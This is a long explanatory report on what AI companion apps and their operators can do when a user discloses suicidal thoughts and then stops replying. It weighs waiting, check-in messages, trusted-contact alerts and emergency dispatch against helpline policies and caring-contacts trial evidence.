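# What an AI companion should do when a user goes silent after a crisis disclosure

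## When a user discloses suicidal thoughts and then stops replying

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for ongoing personal or emotional conversation. Some companies sell chatbots for this purpose, such as Replika, and many people use general assistants like ChatGPT in the same way. Some users tell the companion about suicidal thoughts or plans (a crisis disclosure) and then stop replying. The company that runs the service has to decide what its software does next. It can choose to do nothing, which is also what usually happens if nobody decides.

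In an invented case, Nadia, an adult in the United States, talks to a companion app most evenings. At 1:12 on a Tuesday morning she writes, "I've thought about killing myself. I haven't told anyone." Within seconds, the app acknowledges how bad the night sounds, gives her the number for the US suicide and crisis line, 988, and ends by asking, "Are you safe right now?" Nadia has not replied by 1:45, or by breakfast.

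Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. In all but eight, the chatbot's first reply referred the user to a person or service outside the conversation, and 72.6% of first replies also included a question about the user's safety. But the simulated user always wrote back, first to refuse the referral and then to change the subject, so the study did not test what chatbots do when a user stops replying.

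Nadia's timing and secrecy are also ordinary. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) draws on written accounts from 53 US adults who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis, a state of distress that overwhelms a person's usual ways of coping. About a third had no professional or peer within reach at the time. Only four described active suicidal thoughts, so the sample is better evidence about crises in general than about Nadia's. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health concerns. Although 71.3% were in therapy or on psychiatric medication, 62.4% said they had gone to a chatbot partly to avoid burdening or worrying another person.

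The company may hold the only record that a user is in danger. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (NPR, 2026) reports that Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts before her death but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend.

### Ideation, intent, plan and attempt

The CDC's *Definitions*, which the US public health agency publishes to standardize research, describes suicidal ideation as "thinking about, considering, or planning suicide". A suicide attempt is a non-fatal act that a person carries out against themselves with an intent to die and that could injure them, whether or not it does.

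Clinicians divide ideation more finely. The Columbia scale, a widely used interview, has five steps, which *Psychometric validation of the Columbia-Suicide Severity rating scale in Spanish-speaking adolescents* sets out:

- a wish to be dead;
- active thoughts of suicide, with nothing specific;
- thoughts that include a method, without a plan or an intent to act;
- some intent to act, without a specific plan;
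- a specific plan, with intent.

Intent is how far the person means to act on the thoughts. A plan sets out how and when they would act. The scale categorises behaviour separately, beginning with preparatory acts. *Urgent Psychiatric Consultations for Suicidal Ideation and Behaviors in Italian Adolescents* distinguishes an interrupted attempt, which another person or an outside event stops, from an aborted attempt, which the person stops on their own. Both stop before any injury occurs.

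Nadia's message sits on the second step of the scale. Nepal and colleagues used an almost identical sentence as an opening message at that level, and kept the top two steps for messages such as one saying the user is ready to die that day. But Nadia may be higher on the scale than her message shows. An interviewer places a person on the scale from their answers to questions, and Nadia did not answer the companion's first question, so at 1:45 the company knows only the level she disclosed at 1:12.

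The most forceful responses depend on a finding of imminent risk or an attempt in progress, and Nadia's words establish neither. Imminent risk is a judgement that a person is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves very soon unless someone acts. An attempt in progress means the person has already done something that is meant to kill them or could kill them.

### Kinds of silence

Silence here means that the user sends no further messages after a crisis disclosure, whether for minutes, hours or days. Nadia stopped replying mid-conversation, leaving a direct question unanswered. She may have fallen asleep, lost her signal, left the chat to call 988, or harmed herself. The server log looks the same in each case and doesn't show how likely it is that she harmed herself.

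Silence after a goodnight is different, because the user has closed the conversation. It is also common. In the survey by Ajmani and colleagues, 16% of respondents went to sleep after talking to the chatbot. A person reading the transcript would see whether it ended in a farewell or an unanswered question, but an app that runs only when the user writes will wait in either case.

An absence of several days is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on how often the person normally uses the app. Three missed evenings are unusual for someone who has written every night for four months, but expected for someone who has opened the app only once. To tell these users apart, the company needs a usage history and needs to have decided beforehand to check it for this purpose.

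A user who deletes the app may be tired of the product, embarrassed by what they wrote, or putting their affairs in order before a suicide attempt. Deletion also stops notifications from reaching the phone, so the company cannot contact the user unless the account includes an email address or phone number.

The service can also cause the silence. A free plan can run out of messages, a filter can block a reply, or the company can lock the account. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes the last two. ChatGPT automatically blocks replies that its classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) flag as contrary to the model's safety training, with stricter blocking for minors and people who have not logged in. A review team can also ban users who are planning to harm others. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* likewise lists loss of access as a penalty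 for trying to use its tools to plan violence. A person who discloses thoughts of suicide and of hurting someone else could therefore be cut off mid-conversation.

A malfunction can also cause the silence. In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, 407 of 41,450 chatbot replies, about 1%, contained no text. The user has not gone quiet then and may still be typing. This is the only kind of silence whose cause the company can usually find in its own logs, and treating it as the user's choice would be a bad mistake.

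### How many people this concerns

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the source most writers use, estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so Dawn calculated in *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* that this was about 1.2 million people a week. That is an average of at least 170,000 people a day.

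OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. Its first estimate counted people rather than messages, and only those who showed explicit signs of planning or intent. Nadia's message would fall under the second estimate but quite possibly not the first, so 1.2 million may well understate the number of users in her position.

Both numbers are uncertain. OpenAI warned that they might change materially as its methods improved, and explained that a detector that catches a useful share of these conversations will also flag some harmless ones. Because so few users show these signs, false alarms can far outnumber true cases. Suppose, with invented error rates, that a detector catches 90% of the users who show explicit signs and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. In a week it would flag about 1.1 million people correctly and 8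 million by mistake, so roughly one flagged user in eight would be a true case.

No newer estimate seems to have replaced the 0.15% figure, which Varadarajan and colleagues still relied on in November 2026. The figure covers only ChatGPT, not dedicated companion apps. It also doesn't show how many of the conversations stopped after the disclosure, which is the most important number for setting a policy on silence.

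### What the software can and cannot do

A language model produces text only when a program calls it. In an ordinary chat app, the user's message triggers that call, so when the user stops writing, nothing triggers another one. *Proactive AI* (Yang, 2026) takes this limit as the starting point for a different design. Unless someone has built a further mechanism, the app is running no computation about Nadia at 1:45.

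To send a check-in, a message that the companion sends first, the system needs a scheduler that calls the model at a set time. It also needs stored memory of the conversation, without which the model could produce only a generic greeting. Finally, the company needs a way to reach the user and permission to use it, usually granted through a phone setting that allows notifications.

Yang adds a safeguard against outdated messages. In his example, a user mentions an interview the next day, the system prepares a good-luck message for the morning, and the user then says the interview is off. A simple timer would send the message anyway. Yang's system checks every planned message against the latest state of the conversation before sending it. It can also schedule a time to reconsider instead of storing a finished message. In Nadia's case, the app would schedule a decision for 1:43. Ordinary code,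 not the model, would then check whether she had written in the meantime and whether the rules allowed contact. After that, the model would draft a message or send nothing.

Some of these features already exist. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) examines the code of several projects that can act without a prompt from the user. One, pulse, has a "heartbeat" timer that resets after any activity and accounts for a quiet mode. Another, Leon, searches memory and context for matters worth raising, holds notifications during quiet hours, and waits longer before trying again if the user declined an earlier approach.

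Those defaults suit a reminder about a dentist's appointment, but they could work badly for Nadia. Almost anyone's quiet hours would include 1:43 in the morning, so her check-in would wait until daylight. Yang's framework also makes contact subject to quiet hours, limits on frequency and the user's authorisation. But under an optional rule, after a set period of continuous silence, the next decision must produce a message if outside rules permit one. Neither default was written with a suicidal user in mind, and a company that wants crisis check-ins would have to set their timing separately.

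Even if the companion sends no message, remembering the disclosure can help it respond if the user returns. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk, which the system keeps for a limited time and uses only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. If Nadia came back on Thursday with a question that looked harmless on its own, the companion could take such a note into account in its reply. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which is good, but a reply could still rely on something the user never said. As OpenAI describes them, the summaries only inform replies, so they do not reach a user who stays away.

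To alert someone other than the user, the company also needs that person's name and a working phone number or address. If it plans to call emergency services, it needs the user's location instead, which an IP address typically narrows only to a city or region. In August 2025, OpenAI was still considering whether to let users opt in to having ChatGPT reach a contact for them. It has since introduced a feature called Trusted Contact.

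Even when an account has a linked contact, alerts may not work when they are needed. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts and received no alerts. According to a Reuters story relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), OpenAI replied that linking accounts and activating alerts can take hours, so most of the tests may have finished before the alerts were on. The testers' organisation answered that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough. Whichever explanation is right, a parent who linked an account that evening could not count on an alert that night.

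A human usually reviews an automatic flag before an alert goes out, because detectors make the mistakes described above. Review takes time, and there are few reviewers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of ChatGPT messages. Company policy also limits what reviewers may do. In August 2025, OpenAI allowed them to refer imminent threats against other people to the police but was not referring cases of self-harm, citing privacy.

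### Four possible responses

With those parts in place or missing, the company has four broad courses open to it.

- It can wait. The companion sends nothing and Nadia decides whether to come back. The company can still keep a note of the disclosure for her next visit.
- It can write again, with a check-in after half an hour, or the next day, or both. This takes a scheduler, memory and permission, and it tells nobody else.
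- It can tell someone the user chose. A trusted contact is a person whom the user names in advance for an alert if the user seems at risk. That person can phone or go round, which makes this a route to a wellness check, a call or visit by another person to find out whether someone is safe. If Nadia has named nobody, the option does not exist for her.
- It can send help without consent. Involuntary dispatch means sending police, an ambulance or the fire service to a person who has not agreed or cannot agree. It needs a location, and a dispatcher willing to act on what the company reports.

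A company can combine these options, for instance by writing at 1:43 and alerting a contact if the user doesn't answer within an hour. Each step beyond waiting adds a chance of error, and the last two can produce a false alarm, meaning an alert or dispatch about a person who was not in danger.

Users disagree about how quickly a companion should bring in a human. Varadarajan and colleagues asked respondents to rank six replies to a message in which someone says they are thinking about killing themselves and partly want to. Immediate connection to a human was ranked first by 21.8% and last by 24.8%. The researchers also scored how strongly each person preferred crisis resources or a handover over continued conversation. The average was +1.30 among people with no suicidal ideation in the past year, +0.54 among those with any, and +0.07, close to indifference, among those with two or more markers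 of risk. The people most likely to be in Nadia's place therefore had the weakest preference for crisis resources or a handover. However, respondents were judging replies to someone still in the conversation, so their answers bear only indirectly on a user who has left it.

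## The case for leaving the next move to the user

Many apps do nothing after a user goes silent because nobody built them to do anything else. But some crisis services wait on principle, and their reasons would also apply to a company that could do more.

Supporters of this view argue that people talk about suicide because they keep control over what happens next. A caller who knows the listener will not send anyone can be truthful about how bad things are. If the listener acts without the caller's knowledge, that caller may not confide in anyone again, and others who hear about it may keep quiet too. On this view, when Nadia wrote "I haven't told anyone", she was trusting the app not to tell anyone either. She could also have meant that she wished someone knew, but supporters would leave it to her to say so.

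A New York crisis line takes the strictest version of this position. According to Samaritans NYC's *24-hour crisis hotline*, the organisation does not use caller ID or trace calls, and it takes no action, including sending police or an ambulance, without the caller's consent. It keeps callers' information confidential even after they die. Its stated aim is to let people speak without fear of what will happen to their information, which it considers especially important for people new to seeking support.

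Its volunteers also ask every caller about suicidal thoughts, whatever the reason for the call. Asking matters because many people do not raise the subject themselves. *Suicide Calls Guidance* (Momtazian and McCarthy, 2024) cites a monitoring study of crisis lines in which callers were over 5.6 times more likely to admit to current suicidal thoughts when asked than to bring them up unprompted. The service depends on honest answers, and callers may hold back if they learn that honesty could bring police to their door, though Samaritans NYC gives no figures on whether they do.

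Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argues in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025) that the law should protect conversations with an AI as much as conversations with a doctor or lawyer. He says OpenAI's internal phrase for its approach is "Treat our adult users like adults". But he also accepts exceptions, including human review of threats to someone's life. Doctors, too, can sometimes break a confidence to save a patient, so his comparison supports a strong presumption of privacy, not the New York line's absolute rule.

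### What helplines do when a caller goes quiet

Momtazian and McCarthy wrote their guidance for Nightlines, student-run listening services for students at universities in the UK and Ireland. It includes a template that each Nightline can adapt, with instructions for volunteers when a caller stops speaking. The volunteer keeps offering reassurance and asks the caller to tap or blow into the phone if they are still there. The volunteer then explains that after 30 minutes without a sound, they will assume the line may be faulty and hang up, and that the caller is welcome to ring back before the service closes at 8am.

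The template lifts the normal limit on call length when the subject is suicide, so a caller who is talking can stay for as long as they need, within reason. The normal half-hour limit on silence still applies. The volunteer does not call an ambulance for silence alone. If someone has already called the emergency services, the volunteer stays on the line until the connection ends or the responders arrive.

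Most of this would work in an app. Pressing a button marked "I'm here" would take Nadia as little effort as tapping on the phone. The companion could also tell her in its first reply what will happen if she stops writing, for example that it will not contact anyone and that she can come back at any hour. In the invented case, it asked whether she was safe without telling her what would happen if she didn't answer.

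Momtazian and McCarthy give separate advice for email, which is closer to Nadia's situation than a phone call is. They advise volunteers to err on the side of caution and set out the available support straight away, because the volunteer and the person writing are not present at the same time. Volunteers may also need to say plainly that Nightline cannot call for help for someone who has contacted it by email. Nadia's companion gave her the 988 number, but it did not tell her the limits of what it could do.

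Another volunteer crisis line trains its responders on a case that is more worrying than Nadia's. The caller has harmed himself before and is thinking of doing so again. When asked how likely he is to act, he says 8 out of 10. Soon after the volunteer begins to offer support, the call cuts out. The volunteer rings back, and he rejects the call. Five minutes later the volunteer tries again and cannot get through. The line then stops trying and does not arrange a wellness check, which at this line means a call from another team member.

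The line gives its trainees several reasons for not checking on the caller. He never agreed to a check, and he turned away the volunteer's attempt to continue. He also never gave the second risk rating, which the volunteer asks for after offering support and which must be 5 or higher for a check. The rating requirement is hard to defend because it excludes people who leave at the worst moment, before they can give a second rating. The consent requirement also has a practical basis, since a caller who isn't expecting a stranger to ring may not pick up.

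The rejected call also suggested that someone had the phone and could use it a few minutes after the line went dead. Nadia's app has no comparable sign of life at 1:45, and it can't get one without writing to her.

Neither service leaves everything to the caller. The crisis line rang back twice. When a caller refuses an offer of help, Nightline volunteers repeat it every 15 to 20 minutes, or as they judge appropriate, because suicidal intent can change quickly. Momtazian and McCarthy support this with interviews in which survivors had considered about two-thirds of attempts for less than an hour. A silent caller on an open line can still hear a repeated offer, but Nadia has put down her phone, so she will get no further offer unless the app sends one. A company that respects the user's control as these services do could still write to her again, but it could not tell other people without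 her agreement.

### When helplines act without a clear yes

Nightlines have to decide what counts as agreement to an emergency call, and they must justify their choice. The template gives them three options:

- **Location as implied consent.** If the caller gives a specific location, the volunteer calls for help.
- **Location followed by incoherence or unconsciousness.** The volunteer calls for help if the caller has given a specific location and then stops making sense or passes out.
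- **Explicit consent only.** The volunteer calls for help only if the caller agrees to it.

The location rule is based on the assumption that a person would not say exactly where they are unless part of them wanted help. This is reasonable because the volunteer explains the rule first and tells the caller that sharing a location is entirely up to them. Someone who can't bring themselves to ask for help can then accept it by giving an address. Under both location options, the volunteer also tells the caller that the call for help will go ahead unless they hang up.

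The UK charity Samaritans keeps most conversations confidential but makes an exception for people who cannot decide for themselves. The exception covers all children, and it may cover adults who do not understand the risks, cannot remember the situation they are in, or lose consciousness while on the phone. Even then, Samaritans can act only if it has information that identifies the person.

The incoherence option comes close to requiring volunteers to make a judgement that Nightline forbids. Momtazian and McCarthy tell Nightline volunteers not to assess a caller's mental capacity, since even health professionals find this difficult. A volunteer using the option is supposed to respond to what they hear without deciding whether the caller is competent, but in practice it may be hard to do one without the other.

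Few British helplines require a caller's explicit consent before contacting the emergency services. Momtazian and McCarthy consulted a range of helplines, including Samaritans, Childline and SANEline, and found that all of them would call the emergency services against a caller's wishes in some circumstances. Usually the caller had already taken steps to end their life, the helpline knew where they were, and they had become incoherent or unconscious. The helplines rarely broke confidentiality over suicidal thoughts without immediate risk, and few chose to trace calls. Nadia disclosed suicidal thoughts but gave no location and reported no action, so none of the policies described here would have sent anyone to her at 1:45. The policies differ only in how they handle more serious disclosures than hers.

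Momtazian and McCarthy take an argument for acting sooner from a 2015 paper by Draper and colleagues. In it, a panel of suicide-helpline experts recommended acting without explicit consent to save a caller's life. The panel reasoned that anyone who calls a service with a clear mission to prevent suicide implicitly understands that it will try to keep them safe. It added that a suicidal crisis can narrow a person's thinking until they cannot make a rational decision, and that many people remain ambivalent about dying up to the moment of an attempt.

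The point about implicit understanding applies poorly to companions, because Nadia opened an app she uses for conversation most evenings and had no particular reason to expect a rescue service. The points about narrowed thinking and ambivalence still apply fully, because they concern the person, whatever service she is using. They are the most serious problem for the view in this section, since the person may be in no state to make the choice it protects. Its defenders can reply that nobody can reliably tell that state from an ordinary bad night by reading a chat log, and that people in crisis still want a say. Momtazian and McCarthy cite a 2005 study by Thomas and Leitner in which professionals preferred an authoritarian style of intervention, while clients found it most helpful to be treated as active participants.

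### OpenAI's rule on self-harm and the police

In August 2025, OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police because of the "uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". This rule very probably still applies to adults at the end of 2026, although OpenAI does not seem to have restated it. The company's position is easy to misread because it has changed its practice on violence and made plans for teenagers.

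The changes on violence followed a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. DW reports that OpenAI had banned the suspect's account eight months earlier without telling the police, and that Altman later apologised for this. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post by Edelson, a law firm suing OpenAI, says the company had told a newspaper that referring users to the police too often could distress a young person if officers turned up unannounced. People who oppose sending police to suicidal users raise much the same worry.

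In a letter to a Canadian minister in February 2026, OpenAI described changes to its police referral protocol "for cases involving violent activities". In April, OpenAI said that it notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. For self-harm, the same statement describes offering local crisis resources, encouraging the user to talk to a professional or a loved one and, in the most serious cases, directing the user to seek emergency help, which still leaves the user to decide whether to contact anyone.

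OpenAI's main addition for suicidal adults is the Trusted Contact alert, which *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes as optional. OpenAI's help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, stresses that this is "not an emergency service". A privacy clause on that page allows OpenAI to share information related to trusted contacts with authorities where safety requires it, and to rely on "vital interests" when someone's life is in imminent danger. The clause gives the company a legal basis for some disclosures, but it does not describe a practice of reporting suicidal users. In August 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson gave NPR a list of ChatGPT's responses to signs of risk, which contained refusals, encouragement and crisis resources but did not mention the police.

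*OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports the most recent figure, which is more than 200 referrals by OpenAI to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. This could suggest a change, but OpenAI gave the number in an announcement about preventing violence, and the article does not break it down by type of case. A few of the referrals could have involved suicide. It is implausible that OpenAI refers such cases routinely, though, because it estimates that more than a million users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent every week.

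Teenagers are the exception, at least in OpenAI's published policies. In September 2025, Altman wrote that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents and, if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent, would contact the authorities. Two weeks later, the company announced parental controls and said it was still working on a process for contacting the police. The Swedish edition of that announcement, OpenAI's *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), still said this after OpenAI updated the page in July 2026. The October 2026 version of OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that trained reviewers assess serious self-harm concerns before an alert goes to a linked parent, but it doesn't mention contacting the police. OpenAI may have an unpublished procedure, but a family reading these pages could not rely on one.

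### What a company knows that a helpline does not

An anonymous helpline often cannot act even if its volunteers want to. Samaritans cannot contact callers who do not share their details, except by replying to an email. Samaritans NYC deliberately chose to work this way, which makes its promise easy to believe, because a volunteer without a caller's number or address cannot send the police.

A company usually has much more. Nadia's account may contain her name, email address, phone number, payment details and months of conversation. Months after Sophie Rottenberg's death, her best friend found nearly 1,800 pages of Rottenberg's exchanges with ChatGPT on her laptop, according to NPR. Companies also have ways to share data with the authorities. OpenAI received 10 emergency requests for user data from authorities in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. OpenAI's *Trust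 & transparency* page lists 28 such requests for the first half of 2026. These counts cover all kinds of emergencies, and the authorities initiated contact each time, but they show that a company can disclose account data when a life may be at stake.

A company that leaves the next move to the user is choosing not to act, whereas a helpline may be unable to. That choice is harder to defend after a death than inability would be, and users have more reason to doubt that the company will stick to it. The company could make its promise not to act more credible by holding less data about users. Altman writes that OpenAI is developing security features to keep data private even from its own employees, though he would keep automated monitoring and human review for the most critical risks.

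Having a user's address is different from having permission to use it. A Nightline caller who gives a location has usually just heard what the volunteer will do with it. Nadia typed her billing address months ago to pay for a subscription. If the company treated that as implied consent to an ambulance, it would be applying Nightline's rule without the explanation that makes it fair. The company could explain this when people sign up and again after a crisis disclosure, but some users would then decide to say less, which is the harm that defenders of this view have in mind.

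The company also has months of conversation to help it interpret the silence, which a volunteer answering one anonymous call does not. That history does not always favour stepping in. If Nadia wrote the same sentence in March and came back the next evening to talk about work, the company has some reason to expect her back this time. If she has never written anything like it, or has spent the week saying goodbye to people, the same silence is more worrying.

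Rottenberg's case raises another difficulty for this view. ChatGPT recommended 988 to her, but it is unclear whether she ever contacted it. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. If Reiley is right, a confidential listener can do harm by receiving disclosures that would otherwise have reached a person who could help. Defenders could reply that Rottenberg also kept her suicidal thoughts from her therapist, who could have acted on them, as they would expect if people avoid listeners with the power to intervene. Nobody can now establish her reasons, so her death doesn't settle the question.

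### Loss of consciousness in a text conversation

On an open phone line, a volunteer may hear a caller's speech slur, or hear breathing after the caller stops answering. Samaritans' exception and Nightline's incoherence option both depend on signs like these. A text app receives nothing between messages. Momtazian and McCarthy intend their template to cover instant messaging and email as well as phone calls, but it includes no text version of the tap or advice on recognising unconsciousness in a chat.

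The phone rules also distinguish between a caller who leaves and one who collapses. Under Nightline's location options, a caller can stop the call for help by hanging up, but a caller who gives an address and then passes out with the line open will get an ambulance. In a chat log, both events would appear as a last message followed by nothing. A company that treats every silence the same way will either miss users who have collapsed or override users who chose to leave.

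Text offers some weaker signs. A user who normally writes in full sentences may start sending fragments, with longer and longer gaps between them. The company can compare these with months of earlier messages, which a volunteer on an anonymous phone line can't do. But alcohol or tiredness can produce the same pattern, so it is most informative when the user has already reported an attempt. Voice mode is closer to a phone call because the microphone may pick up breathing or a tap while the session is open, and the companion could ask the user to tap, as a Nightline volunteer does.

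Nadia showed none of these signs. She sent one clear sentence and reported no action. Suppose instead that at 1:12 she had given her address and written that she had already acted, then sent two messages that made no sense and gone silent. Most of the helplines Momtazian and McCarthy consulted would call an ambulance for a caller in that condition. To justify doing nothing, a company would need to hold Samaritans NYC's position that no one acts without the person's consent, and to have told Nadia so before she wrote.

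## The case for the companion writing again

The crisis line that rang its caller back twice did not tell anyone else about him. A companion could do much the same for Nadia by sending her a short, warm message she is free to ignore.

People who favour writing again accept most of the argument for leaving Nadia in control. She would still decide whether to reply, whether to call 988 and whether anyone else learns what she wrote. They disagree with supporters of that argument about what her silence means. She may have chosen to end the conversation, but she may also have felt ashamed of what she had written, or read the crisis number as a polite way of closing the subject. Someone in that state finds it hard to start again from an empty text box, and easier to answer a message that is already there. If Nadia wants to be left alone, she can ignore the message in a few seconds.

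The message also poses little risk to her privacy, because the company already holds the disclosure and would write only to the person who made it. The main risk is that someone else sees the message on her phone, which careful wording can reduce.

Suicide researchers have tested messages like this for decades under the name caring contacts. *Managed care updates of subscriber jail release to prompt community suicide prevention* lists three elements: a simple expression of care, no demand on the person, and a reminder of where to find help. Ursula Whiteside, a clinical psychologist, wants AI companies to use them. She told Frances (2025), in an interview for *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, about a letter in which clinicians, researchers and people with lived experience urged OpenAI and other chatbot companies to draw on caring contacts, among other methods.

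### Letters to people who had refused care

The idea goes back to a trial that began in San Francisco in 1969, which Motto and Bostrom (2001) describe in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Postcrisis Suicide Prevention*. Researchers interviewed 3,005 psychiatric inpatients who were depressed or suicidal. Thirty days after discharge, 843 of them had refused further treatment or dropped out. The team picked 389 of these at random to receive letters, and the other 454 received nothing.

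Each letter came from the staff member who had interviewed the patient in hospital. A typical one said "we hope things are going well for you" and added that a note back would be welcome. The researchers avoided asking for any particular information or action. They typed every letter individually, varied the wording and answered anything the patient had written back. The full schedule was 24 letters over five years, monthly at first and then less often.

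After two years, an estimated 1.7% of the people in the letter group had died by suicide, compared with 3.6% of those who got no letters. Motto and Bostrom called this difference significant (p = 0.043), but they used a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of roughly 0.09, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Over the full five years, the difference was not significant even on the one-tailed test, and by year 14 it had disappeared.

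Only 11 of the 389 patients asked the team to stop sending letters, and about a quarter wrote back warmly. One wrote, "After I threw the last letter out I wished I hadn't." Another called the sender "the most persistent son of a bitch I've ever encountered" and took the persistence as proof of sincerity. These responses may be the paper's most useful finding for a company worried that a check-in will upset people, although the patients had met the person who was writing to them.

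### Fewer repeat episodes, but not fewer people

Later researchers tried cheaper versions. In Australia, Carter and colleagues sent eight postcards over a year, worded much like Motto's letters, to people a hospital had treated for deliberate self-poisoning. *ALGOS*, which summarises the trial, reports that 15.1% of the postcard group poisoned themselves again within a year, against 17.3% of the control group, a difference that chance could easily explain. But those in the postcard group who repeated had episodes at 0.55 times the control group's rate.

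*Efficacy of a short message service brief contact intervention (SMS-SOS)* (Stevens, Sperandei and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern with automated texts. The study enrolled 804 people treated for self-harm at three Sydney hospitals, 373 of whom were to receive nine texts over the following year. Each text used the person's name, expressed concern and encouraged them to phone a crisis service if they needed one. The recipients knew that a computer was sending the texts and that they could not reply.

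Over two years, the text group returned to hospital for self-harm 22% less often than the control group, which Stevens and colleagues put at 123 fewer visits. But about the same share of each group came back at least once (24.1% of the text group and 25.3% of the control group), and the time to a first return did not differ either. Four people in the control group and none in the text group died by suicide, but these numbers are too small to draw conclusions from. Only people assigned to the texts had to give consent, and some declined, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

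In both trials, the benefit seems to have gone to people who harm themselves repeatedly. Neither trial shows that a message prevents any further episodes, and Nadia has not reported harming herself.

### Trials that found little

Comtois and colleagues (2019) sent 11 texts over a year to US service members at risk of suicide, including texts on the first day and in the first week, much earlier than in Sydney. A person handled the replies. According to Florida Tech's *390 Military & Caring Texts*, anyone who answered in distress received a caring response and directions to mental health care, and anyone who seemed suicidal got an immediate phone call. Even so, the texts had no significant effect on current suicidal thoughts or emergency visits. Fewer people in the text group reported a suicide attempt, but this was a secondary result. Some later summaries, including one by Stevens and colleagues,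 say the trial showed no effect on attempts.

In an editorial that Rapaport quotes, Murray Stein and colleagues doubted that 11 texts could change the sense of belonging of service members, who already live among so many people. Their doubt applies less to Nadia, who had told no one.

*Caring E-mails for Military and Veteran Suicide Prevention* (2020) reports a trial in which 1,318 psychiatric inpatients received either 13 e-mails over two years or usual care. Stevens and colleagues cite it as showing no reduction in suicide attempts or returns to hospital.

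The people in *Caring Letters Sent by a Clinician or Peer to At-Risk Veterans* (2024) are the most like Nadia, because they had contacted a crisis line and had not necessarily been in hospital. Among 102,709 veterans, the letters were not associated with suicide attempts, but they were associated with greater use of mental health care, both outpatient and inpatient. It made no difference whether a clinician or another veteran had signed them. MDedge's *What effect can caring message intervention have* likewise describes an analysis of letters to veterans that found more outpatient care but no association with deaths from any cause. If a check-in helps Nadia, it may well be by getting her to a person who can treat her.

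### Contact from clinicians and crisis centres

The most striking result in this literature comes from a programme that involved much more than messages. In *Effectiveness of brief intervention and contact for suicide attempters*, Fleischmann, Bertolote and colleagues (2008) enrolled 1,867 people treated at emergency departments in Brazil, India, Sri Lanka, Iran and China after a suicide attempt. About half received usual care. The rest also had a one-hour session about suicidal behaviour and sources of help, then nine phone calls or visits over 18 months from someone with clinical experience.

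At 18 months, 2 of the 872 people the researchers could trace in the contact group had died by suicide, against 18 of 827 in the usual-care group. But almost the same share of each group had attempted suicide again, 7.6% and 7.5%. *A systematic review of existing brief interventions for youth following suicide attempt* notes that the rate of repeat attempts also varied a good deal between sites. It is hard to see why contact would prevent deaths without preventing attempts. The contacts may have led people to get help sooner after an attempt, or 20 deaths may be too few to give a reliable estimate. Fleischmann and colleagues also lost track of more than twice as many people in the usual-care group as in the contact group, and relied mostly on relatives for the cause of death.

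US crisis centres make follow-up calls too. The 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) sets out a model in which counsellors end a conversation by offering follow-up as needed. Gould and colleagues (2018) interviewed callers who had received such calls, and most said the calls had stopped them from killing themselves. But the study had no comparison group, and people who agree to a follow-up call and then to an interview are probably among the most grateful.

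*Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* (Homan, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) seems to be the newest meta-analysis. It pooled 23 trials that measured repeat attempts and found that brief interventions of all kinds cut the odds of another attempt by 28% (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.95). After adjustment for small studies that may have gone unpublished, the reduction shrank to 16% and was no longer significant. Homan and colleagues consider that adjustment unstable when trials differ as much as these do.

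The pooled figure is weak evidence about messages, because it includes courses of psychotherapy, and Homan and colleagues give no separate estimate for remote contact such as letters, cards and phone calls. Their list of individual trials is less encouraging, because they mark fewer than half of the eleven remote-contact trials as effective. In one of these, a phone call a month after discharge worked, but a call after three months did not. One of the trials they mark as ineffective compared phone calls with face-to-face follow-up, so it could have found no difference even if the calls helped.

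### What carries over to a companion

These trials tested programmes of contact that lasted months or years. Motto and Bostrom expected little from a single letter and hoped that many would have a cumulative effect. A message to Nadia at 1:43 would be similar in tone to their letters, but it would be only one message.

The companion's message would also arrive far sooner than any message in these trials. The San Francisco letters and the Sydney texts both began about a month after discharge, although Stevens and colleagues cite evidence that a third of repeat attempts happen within that month. Other teams have started earlier. Steinberg, Amini and colleagues (2024), in *Implementation of caring contacts using patient feedback to reduce suicide‐related outcomes*, piloted messages on days 2 and 7 with 27 patients. The schedule in *Caring Text Messages for Suicide Prevention in Urban American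 Indian Youth* starts with a text on each of the first three days. A check-in the next morning is therefore close to what researchers have tried. A check-in after half an hour is supported only by reasoning, mainly from evidence that many people act within an hour of first considering suicide.

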